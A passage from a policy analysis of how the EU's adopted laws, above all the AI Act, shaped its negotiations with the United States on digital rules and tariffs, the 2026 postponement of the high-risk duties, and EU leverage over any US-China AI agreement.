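The Biden administration signed the convention in 2024, but Hoxtell considered American ratification under Trump highly unlikely. Canada and Japan, which had supported the American position, had signed but not ratified by June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU may therefore have weakened the text to win partners who never join. The domestic constraint helped the Americans get better terms but did not guarantee ratification.

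### American pressure on European digital rules

The second case directly tests adopted law as a constraint. In July 2025 Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed that most European exports to the United States would face a 15 percent tariff. The Commission said the EU's digital laws were not open to negotiation. Besides the AI Act, these include the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act, which sets rules for dealing with illegal content online.

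The joint statement that followed in August contained a general promise to address unjustified barriers to digital trade. The Commission had cited a constraint, and the text did not commit the EU to amend any of the three laws.

But the United States kept pressing for changes. Within days, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations harmed American companies. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. This pressure doesn't prove that Washington disbelieved the Commission, because Washington could accept that the Commission cannot change a law by itself and still press it to propose a change.

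The EU may also have kept its laws by conceding more on tariffs. It accepted the 15 percent tariff and promised to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. If Trump cared more about tariffs than about digital rules, the EU gave up nothing extra to protect the laws. If he would have accepted a lower tariff in return for changing them, the constraint only shifted the EU's concessions from technology regulation to tariffs, which hurt its exporters. Nobody can tell which is true without internal papers from both sides.

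#### The Parliament and the tariff deal

The EU needed new legislation to cut its tariffs, so the Parliament had a say. In January 2026 the Parliament suspended work on the cuts after Trump threatened new tariffs on European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. Members also wanted the cuts to expire after a set period, and they wanted a way to suspend them if the United States didn't keep its side of the deal.

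Trump dropped the Greenland tariffs that same week. The Parliament deserves only limited credit, because financial markets had fallen and European governments were discussing retaliation. But the suspension shows that the Parliament is willing to hold up an agreement the Commission has already announced, which makes later warnings that it might do so more believable. However, its members were objecting to tariffs and threats against an ally's territory, so a Commission negotiator could not infer that they would reject a deal over the AI Act.

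### Who wanted the AI Act postponed?

In July 2025 the Commission ruled out any pause in applying the AI Act, but in November it proposed delaying the act's duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. These duties had been due to apply in August 2026. Under the proposal they would apply by December 2027, or by August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. The Parliament and the member governments agreed to a postponement in 2026.

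One reading is that American pressure overcame the constraint. The Commission changed its position in less than five months, during a trade dispute in which Washington was attacking European technology rules. American officials had criticized the AI Act in particular, and the Commission had reason to hope a delay would calm them.

But a delay had strong support within Europe. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister called for a pause. In July, dozens of European companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year delay. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness, also wanted the high-risk rules paused. There was also a practical problem, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late.

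The choice of which duties to postpone also points to European motives. The postponed high-risk rules affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers. The rules on general-purpose models fall most heavily on American developers such as OpenAI and Google, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that they became enforceable on August 2, 2026. If the Commission had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, it would more naturally have postponed those. Lutnick made his demand about steel only days after the Commission proposed the delay, which evidently hadn't satisfied him.

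European demand is therefore the better explanation, although American pressure may have helped supporters of a delay win the argument. Trump could threaten the Commission, but a majority of the Parliament and enough member governments still had to vote for the change.

Even on this reading, the postponement makes the constraint less useful, because the Commission said the timetable was fixed and then proposed changing it. The next time it tells Washington that it cannot change an adopted law, American officials can look for European companies and governments that want the law changed, and work with them. They will be more likely to win changes to duties that burden European industry than to rules that mostly affect American developers.

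### Limits agreed between Washington and Beijing

The EU is not part of the talks between the United States and China, so the two countries can reach an agreement without European ratification. A demanding parliament cannot win better terms in a negotiation that its government isn't part of. The EU's influence comes mainly from its market.

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. If Trump and Xi agreed on weak testing standards, American and Chinese companies selling such models in Europe would still have to meet the EU's requirements. The Commission can also learn about some incidents without joining the channel the two presidents have set up.

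A company can avoid these duties by keeping a model out of Europe, and the act doesn't cover military systems. The EU therefore has much more influence over products that developers want to sell widely than over models that a company or government keeps for its own use.

Europe would have more leverage if an agreement needed something only Europeans could supply. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides whether to license their export. If Washington offered China access to these machines, it would need Dutch consent. But the Americans have already negotiated directly with the Netherlands over export controls, much as they did over air travel in 1992. A joint European position would make it harder for the United States to deal with one country at a time, but the member states guard their powers over security.

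The same division would limit the EU's role in talks on military AI. In its decision on the AI convention, the Council instructed the Commission not to discuss or take positions on national security activities at meetings of the convention's members. If Trump and Xi wanted European support for their understanding on human control of military AI, they would have to approach national governments or wait for the Council to agree on a new mandate.

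Washington and Beijing might not want to wait for the EU, which took 20 months to ratify the AI convention after signing it, even though the treaty closely matched European law and had a large majority in the Parliament. If they were in a hurry, they would have good reason to finish an agreement themselves and invite the EU to join later. The EU could then credibly refuse any terms that conflicted with the AI Act, but refusing would win concessions only if Washington and Beijing needed the EU to take part.
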